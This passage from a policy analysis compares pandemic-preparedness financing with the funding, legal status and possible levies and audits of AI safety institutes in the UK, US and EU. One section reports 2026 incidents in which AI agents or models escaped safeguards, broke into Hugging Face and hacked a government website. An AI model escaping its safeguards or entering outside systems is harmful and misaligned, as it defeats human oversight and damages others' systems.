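Germany and Italy also contribute through the European Commission, which pledged about $482 million. Under the scale, China would pay more than ten times its pledge and the United Kingdom more than three times. The United States would pay about half its pledge, but only because the fund is so small. For a fund of $10 billion a year, it would owe $2.2 billion of that, about 17 times its annual WHO dues.

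The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, still supports contributions based on ability to pay in *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025). It wants all countries to contribute, benefit and share in decisions, so that the money no longer counts as charity. A scale of this kind would probably reduce free riding among governments that accept it, but WHO's experience suggests that it would have little effect on governments that don't.

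### Estimates of need and the aid record

The most common estimate of yearly need is $31.1 billion, from a 2022 paper that the World Bank and WHO wrote for the G20. About $26.4 billion of that is for work within countries, and $4.7 billion is for international functions, such as WHO's surveillance. The paper drew on earlier estimates and the costs in national preparedness plans, and extended them to countries without good data. After subtracting what governments and donors could be expected to pay, it estimated that about $10.5 billion a year in new international money was needed.

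The estimates differ much less when they are compared on the same basis. The Independent Panel's $10–15 billion a year and the G20 panel's $15 billion both refer to additional international money, so they should be compared with the $10.5 billion gap rather than the $31.1 billion total. The Independent Panel also wants $50–100 billion available for emergency response, which is separate from preparedness funding.

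Garrett Wallace Brown, David Bell and colleagues at the University of Leeds made a more basic objection in 2024. They argued that the $31.1 billion estimate rested on too little data and took too little account of what poor countries would give up to spend such sums on preparedness. The first point is hard to dismiss, because without an agreed definition of preparedness, the figure after the decimal point is false precision. But the lack of data could make the estimate too low as easily as too high.

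Actual aid has been far below any of these figures. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated aid for pandemic preparedness at about $374 million in 2019. That was less than 1 percent of all health aid, even though the five-year US Ebola funding was still available for most of that year. *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* (2017) had already described a return to a phase of neglect worldwide.

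For 2021 the institute counted about $1.8 billion for preparedness and $37.8 billion for the COVID-19 response. It adjusts for inflation, but the 2019 and 2021 figures come from different editions, so the rise between them is approximate. Even at the peak, preparedness received about 12 percent of the $15 billion the G20 panel had asked for, and roughly one dollar for every 21 that went to the response. Fan and colleagues used the institute's data to estimate $91.6 billion in COVID-19 health support from 2020 to 2023, also mainly for response.

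Total health aid then fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to an estimated $39 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Much of the early decline was the expected end of COVID-19 spending. Health aid fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, as the United States and several European governments cut ordinary aid.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Countries that join it must maintain or increase their own preparedness funding and help to raise more for poorer countries, but only as far as their resources allow. The agreement sets no sum, scale of contributions or penalty, so in practice it does not oblige any country to pay.

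It also relies on the Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which governments created in 2024 by amending the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting and controlling outbreaks. The mechanism is meant to identify sources of money, encourage funders to work together and attract voluntary contributions. The Independent Panel thought it was unclear how the mechanism would work or whether it could reduce the number of overlapping funds.

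The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can't join until they have adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* reports that a vote on the annex is expected in May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect.

The annex could eventually bring in more dependable money than the finance article does. Under a 2011 arrangement for pandemic flu, vaccine manufacturers and other companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay WHO $28 million a year. Unlike governments, they have a commercial reason to pay, because they get virus samples and data in return. The sum is small, and negotiators may not agree on anything similar for other diseases.

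Governments have struggled to agree even on non-binding language. On 25 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly failed to approve a declaration on pandemic preparedness by consensus, after the United States and a few others objected, according to Health Policy Watch (2026). The declaration was likely to go to a vote later. The United Nations (2026) draft described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

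### Reasons to keep central funds small

Spending on preparedness may take money from programmes against diseases that are killing people now. The Global Fund raised $12.64 billion in its latest round, short of the $18 billion target in an earlier Global Fund paper. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, raised a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*, and the Trump administration ended American support. WHO has warned that long-term aid cuts could cause up to two million additional tuberculosis deaths between 2025 and 2035. The case for funding existing disease programmes first is strongest where the alternative is equipment or plans that have no use between emergencies.

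The evidence that the Pandemic Fund works is also weak so far. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) lists more than 140,000 people trained and 12,000 facilities improved, and reports that 52 percent of 31 outbreaks met a target of detection within seven days, notification within one and an early response within another seven, up from 14 percent in the previous report. Response speed is the more useful measure, but the figures come from a subset of projects, possibly not the same ones as before, and there is no comparison with countries that received no grant. Three years is too short to tell whether the trained staff will stay.

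The Pandemic Fund's claim to low costs also calls for caution. The fund puts its operating costs at 0.45 percent of cumulative contributions, which is close to one year's administrative budget divided by everything contributors had pledged since the start. In the June 2025 accounts, administration and the fees of the agencies running the projects took nearly 11 percent of approved funding. That is a much higher figure, though it may well be reasonable for work in fragile countries.

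Critics also see duplication. The Independent Panel lists about ten international and regional sources of money for preparedness or response, including an International Monetary Fund loan scheme that had not financed any preparedness by April 2025. The Pandemic Fund adds a layer between donors and the existing agencies it pays to run its projects. WHO alone accounted for 48 percent of the project money approved by June 2025. Members could have given WHO that money directly, but they would have given up the competition between proposals and the pressure on countries to contribute.

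The Independent Panel proposes a single facility for preparedness and response that could bring future pledges forward in an emergency. This would simplify applications, but it could make preparedness funding less secure between epidemics. A board facing a growing epidemic will spend whatever money is available, as the Pandemic Fund's board did in May 2026, so a combined facility would need a separate preparedness account that it could not spend on response.

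Loans may replace much of the grant money. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, reports that experts expect development banks to become the main outside funders of national health systems, while campaigners warn about debt and undisclosed terms. Loans can suit a hospital or laboratory whose benefits stay within the country, but are much less suitable for cross-border surveillance. Even with an interest-free loan, the country in the earlier example would lose $4 million a year on a network that mainly protects others, so its finance minister would be right to turn the loan down.

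## Applying these designs to institutions that manage AI risk

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most capable AI models. Like health departments, these bodies need skilled staff in place before something goes wrong. The oldest dates from 2023, so none has been through a long quiet period, and the history of pandemic funding is one of the better guides to what might happen during one. Sums below are not adjusted for inflation.

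### Budgets and legal status

The UK AI Security Institute tests powerful models before release and studies how to reduce their risks. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. No statute establishes it, so ministers could merge or close it without new legislation.

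The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million. The department plans to allocate £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030 (DSIT, 2025), 9 percent less than the £66 million planned for 2025–26. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the final year's £60 million would buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first year.

The plan was the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022, and CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the greater security. But the department calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from programmes that underspend or underperform. So although the institute's budget is fairly safe from a yearly contest in Parliament, it is much less safe from reallocation by the department.

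The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center has no statute of its own either, and its money depends on a statement that accompanies NIST's yearly appropriation. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and still follow its instructions.

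For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). House appropriators approved slightly less for the laboratories, $725.4 million. At either level, the money for the center's growth would have to come from NIST's other work.

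In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) put the figure in the House's AI legislation at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Either sum would be an authorization, like the one for Sewage Watch, so Congress could pass it and still appropriate $10 million.

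The center has problems besides funding. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Being closer to the president might bring the center a larger budget, but more money would not stop the White House from suppressing an unwelcome finding.

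The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The European Commission created it within its digital department through a January 2024 decision, and the office carries out the Commission's duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines go into the EU's general budget, so the office does not gain from them.

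Press reports at the launch of the European AI Office put its initial funding at €46.5 million, moved from existing budgets. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. Its money comes from the Commission's administrative budget and the Digital Europe Programme, which ends in 2027. The Commission has proposed folding that programme into the same competitiveness fund that would absorb EU4Health. The AI Act would still require the Commission to supervise developers after 2027, but it sets no funding level for the office to do this work.

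| Institution | Legal basis | Latest budget figure | Length of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | £60 million planned for 2026–27 | Four-year plan to March 2030 |
| US center (CAISSI) | Part of NIST | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 | One year |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | €46.5 million reported at launch | Seven-year plan to 2027 |

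### Public money after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were involved in other security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

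The British government responded in October by announcing an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, equal to half of the institute's four-year allocation. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security and describes it as new money.

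The incidents were probably not the only reason. techUK had already asked for more money for the institute. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the security money partly as a way to give investors confidence. Still, the same government had planned a year earlier to hold the institute's budget flat, so the timing suggests the start of a surge.

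How long the £120 million has to last matters as much as its size. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. If the institute spent it all in one year, its budget would rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. It would then have to dismiss many of the people it had just hired.

By November, the American center had received no comparable increase, and its allocation was still $10 million. The request for $28 million predated the incidents. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October and gave it 120 days to report, but its task under the charter is to find ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

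Congress had not passed any regular appropriations for fiscal 2027 by 1 October. A stopgap law funded military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Such laws usually treat other programmes the same way. Members of Congress responded to the incidents mostly with bills that would place duties on companies.

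A budget increase for the EU AI Office would have to fit into the last year of the EU's seven-year budget plan. The Commission would probably have to take the money from other digital programmes.

### A reserve for AI incidents

A reserve fund could pay for tracing what an AI agent had done, testing the model involved and repairing public computer systems. The hard part would be defining what triggers a payout, as it was for the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

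A reserve fund for AI incidents could fail to release money when it is needed if its definition of an incident is too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only if the incidents involve systems offered to others and occur outside structured testing. The breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a reserve fund with the same definition would not have released money in response.

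The World Health Organization's contingency fund is a better template, since its officials can release a small first payment within a day on incomplete evidence. An AI fund could do the same whenever an AI model enters an outside system without authorisation, whether or not the model is being tested. Larger payments could require stronger evidence. A 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow for the first payment, because software agents can do damage within hours.

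A cash reserve would not be enough on its own, as Finland found when it had to buy masks in 2020, so the British plan for a standing unit is at least as important. The unit's £40 million could keep investigators employed between incidents, and a reserve could pay for extra help during them.

### Several years of money for evaluators

Among the things these institutions pay for, steady funding matters most for evaluation staff. They can often earn far more at the companies whose models they test, and a yearly budget gives them another reason to leave. If an institute lost 15 percent of its skills each year, as assumed in the earlier example, and didn't replace them, almost two-fifths would be gone in three years.

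The UK's four-year plan suits this work reasonably well. In the United States, Congress could provide money one year ahead, as it has for veterans' medical care since fiscal 2011. Those services kept running during the 2013 government shutdown, when agencies that depended on new appropriations had to send staff home. For the AI center, Congress might fund two years at the start and then add another each year, so that managers always had time to hire. This would leave less unspent money at risk of being diverted than BioShield's ten-year account did.

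The center would also need permission to hire enough people to use the money. The House committee's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the limit, saying that the right number was not yet clear. If Congress increased the appropriation but kept the limit, the center could end up with unspent money that Congress could take back.

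### Proposals for AI levies and fees

Most published proposals for taxing AI companies have had aims other than safety testing. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which developers would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It would yield nothing in ordinary years because it would apply only to profits that are large relative to the world economy. John Bridge argued in 2022 that courts might be unable to enforce such a promise once the sums were enormous.

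In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that governments take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue companies earn from AI models and redistribute it, because AI might eliminate many jobs. Later that year Senator Mark Kelly proposed that leading AI companies contribute to an AI Horizon Fund for retraining and infrastructure. A fund with so many possible uses would attract strong supporters, but evaluators would have to compete with them for the money.

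The economist Lawrence Summers argued against such taxes in general in 2017, when Bill Gates suggested taxing robots. Summers saw no good reason to single out robots among the many technologies that save labour, and warned that the tax would hold back production. His argument is weaker against a small fee for inspecting a product that may harm people other than its buyer and seller. The fee recovers a cost that the product creates, and it can be small enough not to change how much AI people use.

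Regulators in other fields already charge such fees. American drug companies have paid for product reviews since 1992. Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration collect the money only while the agency's ordinary funding stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. This is a much stronger guard against displacement than the one in the Prevention and Public Health Fund. But the fees came with deadlines for the agency's reviews, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A levy on AI developers should therefore not entitle them to faster reviews.

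The European Commission charges very large online platforms for supervising them, up to 0.05 percent of each company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the fees in place for the time being. A cap based on net income would suit AI poorly, because a developer with large sales and no profit would pay nothing.

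New York has come closest to an AI levy. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large AI developers and makes those developers share the office's running costs.

### A levy of 0.1 percent

Suppose that a government charged two large developers 0.1 percent of their revenue, and that together they earned $87 billion a year:

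$87 billion × 0.001 = $87 million

A customer paying $20 a month for a chatbot would account for two cents of it.

The revenue figure is an estimate based on press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. The combined figure is therefore somewhere between $105 billion and $135 billion.

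Annualised revenue is usually one recent month multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a growing company earned in the past year. A company whose revenue doubled steadily over a year would have earned about 72 percent of its year-end annualised figure. That gives $76 billion to $97 billion for the two developers, with a midpoint of about $87 billion. If they grew faster than that, their revenue for the past year was lower.

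The yield of $87 million is close to the actual cost of a national institute. It is about £65 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table compares it with the AI Security Institute's planned budget and with a budget of £100 million, which assumes that the additional £120 million covers three years.

| Combined revenue | Yield at 0.1 percent | Share of a £60 million budget | Share of a £100 million budget |
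|---|---|---|---|
| $174 billion (doubled) | $174 million (£130 million) | 216% | 130% |
| $87 billion | $87 million (£65 million) | 108% | 65% |
| $43.5 billion (halved) | $43.5 million (£32 million) | 54% | 32% |

If revenue halved, the levy would cover only 54 percent of the smaller budget and leave a gap of almost £28 million. If the institute saved its surplus of about £5 million from each ordinary year, it would need nearly six such years to fill the gap once.

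A better method is to set the budget first, then divide it among developers in proportion to their revenue. Raising £60 million (about $80 million) would take 0.093 percent of revenue at the higher figure and 0.185 percent at the lower one. The institute's income would be the same in both cases, and the difference would be very small for the companies. Swiss stockpile charges work similarly, whereas revenue from Finland's fixed fee shrank.

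The calculation also assumes that one government can tax worldwide revenue. The UK could more easily tax sales to British customers. If those sales made up 5 percent of worldwide revenue, a 0.1 percent levy would raise only about $4 million, and funding the institute would require a rate of about 1.85 percent. That is close to the 2 percent digital services tax the UK already charges large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces.

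The American center would have the opposite problem, because the full $87 million is more than eight times its current budget, and even half of it exceeds the $28 million the administration requested. Unless Congress also let the center spend the money, most of it could pile up in the Treasury, as the nuclear waste fee did.

### Audits and evaluators that companies pay for

A government can also make developers pay directly for safety work. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The state doesn't need a large budget for this, and developers have to pay for the audits even if legislators lose interest in AI.

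Developers have made similar promises voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

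The pledges can take effect long before 2028, which is an advantage when models change quickly. They also let a company work out what evaluators need before a legislature writes it into law. But a company that wants to save money or avoid an embarrassing result can narrow the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. Illinois developers will not be free to do either unless lawmakers change the rule.

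Congress could end the Illinois audit before it starts, but it would have to do so in a public vote. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent verification of the largest models. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that this version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

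Both kinds of audit still require public staff. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would require reviews by the National Security Agency. Public staff also have to check the auditors and read their reports, or a state could repeat France's mistake of trusting employers to stock masks.

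An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. A version of the Swiss guarantee fund would reduce that problem. All large developers would pay into a common pool, and a public body would choose each developer's auditor and pay the auditor from the pool. A company could not save money by skipping its audit, or find a more agreeable auditor by offering a higher fee.

### Limits of the comparison with pandemics

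AI evaluations may become outdated much faster than vaccines or masks expire. A test that was difficult for last year's models may be easy for this year's, or its answers may have leaked into their training data. Suppose a set of tests costs £3 million. Replacing it costs £600,000 a year if it stays useful for five years, but £4 million a year if it lasts nine months. A short useful life is a good reason not to buy tests years ahead, but it strengthens the case for multi-year staff funding, since the same people can keep writing new tests. Pandemic planners face a similar choice between storing a particular vaccine and keeping the ability to design another.

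The payers would also be few, rich and able to press the government. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The UK's new biosecurity programme also depends on the industry for help in kind, as OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits and access. A developer unhappy with how the government treated it might delay such help.

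Parliament or Congress could reduce the pressure by fixing the formula in law and having the tax authority collect the money, so that evaluators never negotiate their budget with the companies. The companies' interests don't always conflict with public testing, and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the center more money and support. But a formula offers little protection when the government takes the companies' side, as it might to keep their investment.

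Institutions that manage AI risk may never have long quiet periods. More than half of American voters said in an NBC exit poll in November that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates, and a new cross-party group in the House plans to respond quickly to AI incidents. If a serious incident happened every few months, a reserve fund would often run out, and evaluators would keep leaving their normal work to deal with emergencies, much as CDC staff do.

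But the American center's budget was still $10 million after a summer of alarming news, which suggests that attention doesn't reliably produce money. Attention can also concentrate on one danger. If every headline is about hacking, work on biological misuse may get little attention for a while.

Protected money can also lock in an early mistake. BioShield bought mainly for three threats, and the UK stockpiled mainly for flu. Governments know less about AI risks than they knew about infectious diseases in 2004. The American center's purpose has already changed along with its name. NIST's 2027 request would pay for tests of cyber and biological threats, but it also lists the "global adoption of American AI" among the center's aims. A ten-year appropriation on those terms might protect work to promote AI companies as firmly as work to test their models.

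Legislatures can lower this risk by fixing an institute's budget for longer than its list of tasks. They might guarantee the budget for four years, while an outside panel reviews the institute's priorities every year and publishes the results. A levy needs a review date too, but it should continue at the old rate if the legislature does nothing, so that it doesn't lapse as the Superfund taxes did.
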